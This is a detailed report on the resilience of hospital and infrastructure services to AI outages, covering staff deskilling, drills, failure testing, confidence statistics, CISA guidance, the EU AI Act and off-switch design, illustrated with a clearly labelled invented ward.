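Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. A hospital can estimate how soon this will happen. If a fifth of the ward's nurses leave each year, regardless of how long they have worked there, the share who were there before the AI is 0.8 to the power of the number of years:

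| Years since the AI arrived | Nurses who worked on the ward without it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

Some new nurses will have learned at other hospitals to work without AI, but there will be fewer of them each year as those hospitals buy similar systems. After five years, a night shift of three has about a 30% chance (0.67³) of including nobody who worked on the ward before the AI. Whoever makes the rota can prevent this at no cost while enough of the longer-serving staff remain.

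There is no clear evidence so far that learning colonoscopy with AI produces weaker doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors, some of whom had trained with AI. Those who had did better, but in a group of six, one talented doctor could account for the difference.

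The less experienced doctors in Norway had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they had learned the basics. Their results can't show what happens to someone who learns with AI from the first day. In the same exchange of letters as van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the software's marks instead of searching the bowel systematically. They recommend that trainees have regular sessions without AI, with formal tests of competence.

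A hospital could require new nurses to complete several rounds without AI scores, while an experienced colleague checks their judgement, before they start using the AI. Most of the extra time would fall in the first weeks, when new staff are slow anyway. The hospital would also have a record of each nurse's initial ability, which it could compare with later results.

### Replacing heart-monitor technicians in Ohio

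In November 2026, Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center, a large hospital in Ohio, was preparing to replace dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms on screens and alert bedside staff in an emergency. Wilkins (2026) reported this in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*, drawing on a report by the local newspaper, the *Springfield News-Sun*.

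The hospital's stated reason was to "bring critical information closer to the bedside" and so support more direct care. There is some logic in this, because if a technician has to notice an abnormal rhythm, find the right nurse and phone, each step takes time and can fail. An alert sent straight to the nurse removes two of those steps.

Wilkins lists several risks: more false alarms for nurses, more exposure to internet outages and cyberattacks, and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence). A member of the public whose mother was having surgery there talked to several nurses and said the change would give them more work. The technicians' union was meeting the hospital to discuss what would happen to the workers.

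Staff shortages are a common argument for automating hospital work, although the hospital's quoted statements don't mention a shortage. Wells and Park (2026) dispute that the US has a shortage of nurses. Their report, *AI Comes for Nursing*, is from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of AI companies. They also write that hospitals often expect nurses to adopt untested tools without saying who is responsible for the tools' errors.

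How well technicians can protect patients in an outage depends on what fails. If the software that recognises dangerous rhythms stops but the heart traces still arrive, technicians can read the traces themselves. If the network fails, their screens go blank and only people at the bedside can help. In the Philips recall, technicians were at work throughout but missed events that the software never passed to them. Before cutting the posts, the hospital should list the failures that technicians now cover and name who will cover each one instead.

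Hospitals can also combine staff with software. Cleveland Clinic's *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring* describes a central unit where about a dozen technicians at a time monitor 1,100 to 1,200 patients, or nearly 100 each. An algorithm flags the patients who need attention. The clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* reports that the unit's rate of detecting and reporting an approaching cardiac arrest rose from 79% to 84%. This shows that a small staff can monitor many patients with software, but not how they would manage without it. One person can't watch 100 unsorted heart traces, so the unit would need its own outage plan.

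Job cuts are also harder to reverse than a loss of practice. An out-of-practice nurse can improve within weeks, but a hospital that has dismissed its technicians has to recruit and train new ones. A hospital would be prudent to keep some technicians until the new system has been through at least one long outage or a realistic rehearsal of one.

### Comparing the remedies

The costs below are for the invented ward, assuming that 20 nurses work there in total:

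| Remedy | Evidence that it preserves skill | Staff time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each nurse checks five patients a month without seeing their scores | Conflicting results from colonoscopy | 100 hours |
| Each nurse practises on simulated patients for 20 minutes a month | Good for some hand skills, little for judgement | 80 hours, plus a trainer |
| Nurses judge each patient before seeing the score | Less reliance on wrong answers in an experiment, long-term effect unknown | About 120 hours |
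| One extra nurse on duty at all times | None on skill, but it provides someone to do the work | 8,760 hours |

**Scheduled work without AI.** Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend planned practice with the AI off. Turning the AI off removes a safety measure for patients. A ward can avoid most of this loss by keeping the model running and hiding the scores only from the nurse who is practising, while the nurse in charge still gets the alerts. The hospital should announce the exercise as practice rather than disguise it as a fault, because Bainbridge warned that operators lose trust in a system that appears to fail more often.

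Short, frequent simulator sessions seem to work better than a yearly course. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise CPR on a manikin at different intervals. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 15% of those who practised yearly. CPR is mainly a physical skill, so the same schedule may not suit practising the judgement needed to run a ward.

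The equipment for practice can be simple. Bainbridge thought that a very basic simulator could teach how a process behaves, and that only fast, precise reactions needed a realistic one. For the ward, paper charts showing 20 patients over a night would be enough. The cases should vary, because staff can't rehearse faults that no one has foreseen, and nurses who practise only one script may memorise it without learning how to decide.

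Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them make their own decision before seeing it. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received the suggestion with an explanation, but they liked these designs less. The experiment measured single decisions, so it can't show whether people keep their skills for years. Sánchez also favours forming a view before consulting the AI, but as part of a conceptual framework, not as a tested remedy. Teaching staff about AI's weaknesses isn't enough by itself. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice misled even doctors who had received AI training.

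During routine rounds on the ward, the nurse could tap "worried" or "not worried" for each patient before the software shows its score. At 10 seconds a patient and six rounds a day, this takes 20 minutes a day for 20 patients. The software must never delay an urgent alert to wait for the nurse's answer.

**Minimum staffing.** One extra post around the clock takes about five full-time employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and each employee works perhaps 1,750 of them. This takes more than 70 times as much staff time as any other remedy in the table. But practice cannot make up for having too few people on a shift to do the manual rounds in the outage plan. The hospital can recover some of this time by giving the extra person other work that can stop immediately, such as training or stock control.

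The ward could reasonably have nurses make their own judgement before seeing the system's on every routine round, have them practise on paper cases once a month, and keep enough staff for the smallest workable outage plan. Of the three measures, judging first has the weakest evidence of long-term benefit, but it produces a continuous record of how well nurses do unaided.

### Measuring skill before an outage

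Results achieved with the AI can hide a large decline in what people can do alone. Suppose the model detects 90% of patients who are getting worse, nurses working alone detect 80%, and the two miss patients independently. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If the nurses' own detection rate falls to 60%, the combined misses rise only to 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. A hospital that tracks only the combined result would see detection slip from 98% to 96%, but in an outage detection would fall to 60%. This is a good reason to measure performance with and without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues propose.

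Individual results vary too much to be a useful warning. One experienced doctor in the Norwegian trial went from 36.1% before AI to 28.5% after it, while another went from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the second doctor's later rate is based on only 47 examinations. A hospital would need about 825 examinations before and 825 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one in a single doctor. The Norwegian doctors typically did about 100 in each phase. With so few examinations, a manager who rewarded or punished doctors for their results would mostly be responding to chance.

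Combining the results of the whole team helps, and so does a running total that reacts to a cluster of errors. The Japanese team used a method of this kind, *cumulative sum* analysis. The ward could apply it to old cases in which a patient got worse. Each week the nurses look at ten such cases, without scores, mixed with patients who stayed well. For each patient who got worse, the ward updates one total for the whole team:

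1. Start at zero.
2. Add 6 if the nurse misses the patient.
3. Subtract 1 if the nurse identifies the patient, but never go below zero.
4. Investigate when the total reaches 24.

The total tends to rise if nurses miss more than one patient in seven, and otherwise to fall back to zero. Four misses in a row are enough to reach 24, and so are six misses in 18 cases. If the normal miss rate is 10%, the total reaches 24 by chance about once in 430 cases, or every ten months. If the miss rate doubles to 20%, the total reaches 24 after 46 cases on average, or less than five weeks. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but detect a real decline later.

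A nurse could avoid missing anyone by marking every patient as deteriorating, so the ward should also record how often nurses raise a concern about patients who stayed well. The ward also needs to change the test cases regularly, or staff will remember the answers. Complete paper charts can't replace this test because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

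Paper cases don't measure speed, so twice a year two nurses can do a full manual round while somebody times them. If each check now takes eight minutes instead of the five assumed in the outage plan, hourly checks of all 20 patients need 2.7 nurses instead of 1.7. The hospital then has to revise the plan or have nurses practice more.

When the total reaches 24, the ward should first look for an ordinary cause, such as an unusually hard set of cases or several new nurses starting at the same time. If there is none, the ward can move from monthly to weekly practice and see whether the total falls. Managers should use the results to plan training, not to discipline anyone. Nurses who fear punishment may share the answers, which would keep the total near zero while their ability declined.

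## Testing the failure modes and meeting legal requirements

A hospital has to cause failures on purpose to learn whether the tablet will warn nurses that the scores have stopped and whether anyone will then take over, because it can't learn this from paper cases. Unlike a routine proof test, which checks that a complete system still raises an alert, these tests check what happens when part of the system is missing.

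The tests should start on spare equipment, away from patients. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, similarly recommends that industrial sites start with purpose-built test equipment, move to more realistic systems that are not in use, and test on live systems last.

For each test, the hospital should record how long it takes, from the moment of the failure, for a person to notice, for the system to reach its safe state, and for a nurse to accept responsibility for the beds. It should also record the number of events missed. On the invented ward, testers add five invented patients, like the one in bed 21, who get worse at different times during the test. If the scores stop, an observer follows the nurses and shows them cards with these patients' vital signs. A patient counts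 as missed if no nurse responds within 30 minutes of the score reaching 5 points.

### Cutting each supply

| What the tester cuts | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Mains power to the gateway | The battery takes over and the tablet shows how long it will last |
| Mobile link | The local model takes over and the tablet shows the backup message |
| Cloud model, with the link still working | The same |
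| One patient's sensor | The tablet removes that patient's score once the last readings are too old |
| Gateway | All the scores disappear and the tablet shows "Start manual rounds" |

Each cut has to outlast the longest time limit in the design. A five-minute cut would end before the ward's ten-minute limit, so the tester wouldn't learn whether the tablet sounds its alarm.

Pulling out a plug causes a complete failure, which is the easiest kind to detect. The tester should therefore repeat the network test with traffic blocked in one direction, and again with half the messages dropped at random. Network emulation software can do both. The tester should also repeat the power test at low voltage.

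### Cutting several together

Six parts can fail in 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. Testing all 35 combinations on spare equipment, at 15 minutes each, would take under nine hours. On the live ward, the hospital should test only the few combinations with a likely shared cause, such as the gateway's mains supply with the mobile link, or the cloud model with the sign-in service.

The tester should then restore everything at once, as the electricity company would. This shows whether the surge of current trips a breaker and whether six hours of stored readings set off a dozen outdated alerts.

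### Sending late and wrong data

Testers should send false data only for invented patients, because a nurse might treat a real patient on the basis of a false reading.

| What the tester sends | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Correct readings, 40 minutes late | The tablet shows no current score and lists any past danger for a check |
| The same pulse for 20 minutes | The software reports a frozen sensor |
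| Readings dated an hour in the future | The software rejects them and alerts a technician |
| Readings from beds 21 and 22, swapped | The software will probably not notice |

Readings swapped between patients pass every check on the data because they are recent, plausible and from working sensors. Testing for swaps is still useful because it shows that the ward needs a manual check. For example, a nurse could count each patient's pulse once a shift and compare it with the reading on the tablet.

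### Running an unannounced drill

In the last test, the people on duty have to respond without preparation. Staff know a drill will happen within the next three months, but not when. An observer can still see the real scores and ends the drill if a real patient gets worse. Once the nurses have responded, the observer tells them it was a drill.

These results are invented:

| Test | A person notices | Safe state | A nurse accepts the beds | Patients missed |
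|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway off at 2 p.m., staff warned | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 0 of 5 |
| Readings 40 minutes late | Never | Never | Never | 5 of 5 |
| Gateway off at 3 a.m., unannounced | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 27 minutes | 2 of 5 |

The tablet reached its safe state equally quickly by day and by night, so the delay at 3 a.m. happened after that point. Suppose the observer finds that when nobody accepted the beds, the tablet called a phone that only the day shift carries. The hospital can fix that at no cost, but a test at 2 p.m. would not have revealed it. The late readings revealed a different fault: the software treated the time a reading arrived as the time it was taken.

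### How little a few tests prove

If the system truly misses a share p of events, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

After 30 trials without a miss, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate, p, is 9.5%. A system that misses 9.5% of events would still pass all 30 trials about one time in 20.

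| Trials without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single miss raises the number of trials needed to show a miss rate below 1% from 299 to 473. One miss in 30 trials is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 15%. If engineers change the software after a miss, they have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

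The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the ward runs 15 tests and counts the results for all 20 beds each time, which gives 300 results. Beds in the same test share a gateway and tend to fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 300 results are worth only

300 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 29 independent trials,

and the highest plausible miss rate is back at about 10%.

A hospital can run ten varied trials a night on spare equipment and reach 300 in a month. It can't run drills with staff nearly as often. Two drills a year for two years gives only four results, and even if all four succeed, the true failure rate could still be 53%. Drills are good for finding faults such as a wrong phone number, but a hospital shouldn't use them to claim a success rate.

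### Evidence from real outages and deliberate failures

*Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) found 76 reports of safety problems during outages of electronic patient records. In 46% of them, hospital staff had not followed the outage procedures or had none. Staff had carried out the procedures successfully in only 28%. People file such reports when something goes wrong, so these figures probably understate how well prepared hospitals are. The US government's SAFER guides for electronic records recommend an unannounced drill at least once a year. No published trial appears to have tested whether these drills reduce harm to patients.

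Internet companies go further and cause failures in systems that customers are using. Netflix has a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its servers at random during working hours, and the company also rehearses the loss of a whole Amazon region. When Amazon's database service in Virginia failed in September 2015, Netflix by its own account had only a brief disruption, and it credited these exercises.

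Facebook's outage in October 2021 shows the limits of such exercises. The company had rehearsed losing entire data centre regions, and it said this practice helped engineers restart its services safely. However, it had never rehearsed losing the network that connects all its data centres. When that network failed, its services were down for about six hours.

Testing a live system can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps after a loss of electricity. Delays had pushed the test to a night shift that was poorly prepared for it, and operators had disconnected the emergency cooling system. A hospital should therefore decide beforehand when to cancel a drill, such as when a nurse is missing or a patient is unusually sick, and should never disable a safeguard that patients might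 need during the drill.

### What CISA and its partners advise

Nine agencies from seven countries published the guidance on 3 December 2025. It covers AI in *operational technology*, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment in places such as power stations and waterworks.

Much of the advice is for buyers, who should first ask whether an established method without AI would meet the need. Some industrial devices now contain AI that works only with an internet connection, so buyers should ask vendors whether the product can run on site or without constant access to the vendor's cloud. The contract should set out when the operator can switch AI features off. Vendors that find signs that the AI can give improper advice should tell their customers.

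Every process that uses AI needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set performance and safety thresholds below which the non-AI system takes over. Their emergency procedures should also explain how to bypass or replace the AI. CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, partly because a problem can get worse before operators notice it.

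The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need during an outage. It recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. A worker may be able to hear that a pump is running badly even when the network is down.

Its firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because they can produce plausible but false information. A language model that explains alarms to a grid operator doesn't break this rule as long as the operator still sees the original alarms. If the model filtered out some alarms, it would be making a safety decision.

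All of this is voluntary, and the guidance sets no time limit for returning to manual control and no minimum number of tests. A site could follow it and still have a fallback that takes an hour to start. A buyer can set both requirements in the contract, such as ten minutes to reach the safe state and 300 trials without a failure.

### What the EU AI Act demands and permits

The EU AI Act sets binding rules for "high-risk" AI systems, and four of its articles matter most here. A *provider* is the company that supplies the system, and a *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.

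| Article | What it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The provider tests the system before sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance | Which thresholds, and how many tests |
| 14 | People overseeing the system can interrupt it, and it halts in a safe state | What counts as a safe state, and how fast the system must reach it |
| 15 | The system is as resilient as possible to errors and faults | Whether to have a backup: the Act says only that resilience "may" come from backup or fail-safe plans |
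| 26 | The deployer suspends use on finding reason to think that the system presents a risk | How the deployer would discover the risk |

Article 14's requirements also apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". A ward could reasonably meet them with a button that removes the scores and displays an instruction to start manual rounds, while the sensors keep recording. A button that froze the old scores on the screen would stop the AI but leave the ward in an unsafe state. The article sets no numerical limit that an inspector could test the button against, unlike California's 30-second rule for robotaxi companies.

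Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, adds that no public authority can use the stop function that Article 14 requires. Authorities can order a provider to withdraw or recall a system, but the people using the system decide whether to stop it. Even so, the Act goes further than most of the 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI that Perez examined. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam.

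None of the four articles applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). AI that acts as a safety component in electricity or water supply falls under the earlier date. Software that scores patients' risk is often a medical device, which would normally put it under the later date. But in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly, so a hospital should check the current position before buying.

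The delay also gives a standards committee time to publish details of how providers can comply, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Providers and deployers must already help their staff understand AI, and a hospital could cover outages in its staff training.

### Functional safety standards

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on equipment doing the right thing when it has to, such as a valve closing when pressure rises. The main general standard, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four levels by how rarely they fail. For equipment that acts only occasionally, the limits can be compared with the number of trials needed:

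| Level | Must fail on fewer than | Trials without a miss to show this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Thirty clean trials are therefore just enough for the failure rate allowed at the lowest level. The standard also requires evidence of how engineers designed and checked the equipment, because relying on testing alone is impractical at the higher levels. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

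Newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes ways to use AI in safety functions, such as having a simpler, non-AI system supervise the AI, much like the Simplex design. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. Such standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. CISA and its partners warn that most international AI standards suit office computing better than industrial control, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure.

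### Whether resilience rules cover wrong answers

Banks and insurers have separate rules on keeping services running. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that firms can use these rules to detect an outage but not an AI system that keeps giving wrong answers. In Shelby's example, a bank's model scores loan applications for a new group of customers and becomes less and less accurate. The model still scores every application on time, so it never exceeds a time limit.

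The rules are broader than this suggests. British financial firms must set an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption that a service can suffer before it causes intolerable harm. The tolerance must specify a length of time but can also include any other relevant measure, and Shelby's summary refers to the "duration or extent" of disruption. In its guidance, the regulator tells firms to consider corrupted or manipulated data in their tests. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, damage to the integrity of data can count as an incident, but only if the security of the firm's systems is compromised. A model can become inaccurate without any such compromise.

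The rules permit firms to count wrong answers, and partly encourage it, but don't clearly require it. Shelby is right that a firm that measures only time will miss wrong answers. The proposed remedy is to decide in advance how inaccurate a service can become before it counts as failed. The hypothetical ward could set two limits, ten minutes without scores and a 15% miss rate on test cases. The nurses would return to manual rounds if the system exceeded either limit.

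### Whether any rule requires a service to work without AI

Perez objects that although hospitals, banks and utilities have to plan for emergencies, neither the emergency planning rules nor the AI laws require them to be able to deliver their services without AI.

This is true of the texts that Perez cites. The US health privacy rules, for example, require an emergency plan, but the plan is meant to protect patients' data while the hospital's systems are down. Article 15 of the EU AI Act permits backup plans but does not require them.

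Other rules come closer to requiring a test without AI. NERC's standard EOP-008 requires grid operators to have a plan for losing their main control centre and to be able to switch to backup facilities within two hours. Once a year, they must test the plan and run on the backup for at least two hours. US hospitals that treat Medicare patients need an emergency plan that covers continuity of operations, and must hold two exercises a year. A grid operator or hospital that couldn't function without its AI might struggle to comply. However, the operator could still meet the standard if its backup centre ran the same AI as the main one, and the hospital could rehearse a flood with all its AI working. Perez's conclusion therefore holds, but organisations could use the tests they already have to run to practise working without AI. A hospital could run one of its two exercises with the AI off at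 little extra cost.

Perez proposes a legal duty to keep up a minimum service during an AI outage, enough to sort patients by urgency or maintain the water supply. Each sector would set its own minimum. The case for a law is that an organisation saves money every day by cutting the staff it would need in a rare outage, while patients or customers bear much of the harm when one happens. The minimum is hard to set. If it is too high, hospitals may avoid useful AI because they can't afford the staff to work without it during an outage.

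### Designing the off switch before launch

Some hospitals are designing off switches for AI tools before the law requires them. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, an Indiana hospital group, and other health technology leaders now design the off switch before a tool goes into use.

Perez's study of past incidents supports doing this early. In about 80% of 1,213 cases of harm involving AI, the system was not stopped. Among the cases where the harm was physical and a stop would have been possible, 51 lacked the technical means to stop the system and 13 lacked the legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents and agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

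The hospital has to decide who can use the switch. On the example ward, any nurse might be allowed to hide one patient's scores, while only the nurse in charge could turn off all 20. Pressing the switch by mistake would remove monitoring from the whole ward, so it should require confirmation. The switch also has to work when the mobile link is down, so it can't exist only on the cloud company's website.

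Stopping a model doesn't cancel the instructions it has already sent, as Perez points out. If an AI system adjusts a drug pump, the stop switch has to cancel any pending changes and leave the pump at a dose a nurse has approved. Testers should press the switch while changes are pending and measure how long the stop command takes to reach every device.

Staff also need information once the AI is off. Parkview has a separate copy of its patient records that clinicians can read, but not change, when the main system or the hospital network is down (*Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*, from Becker's Hospital Review). Clinicians can open it on a smartphone over the mobile network. This protects against a failure inside the hospital, but if a storm also knocked out the phone masts, they would have to use paper records.

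An off switch is simplest where the AI only advises. The Becker's Hospital Review article *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?* reports that at WakeMed, a hospital group in North Carolina, a person has always stood between the AI and the patient. Turning off such a tool removes its advice but doesn't stop the treatment. Where AI controls the treatment directly, the hospital needs a tested replacement for the AI before anyone can safely turn it off.
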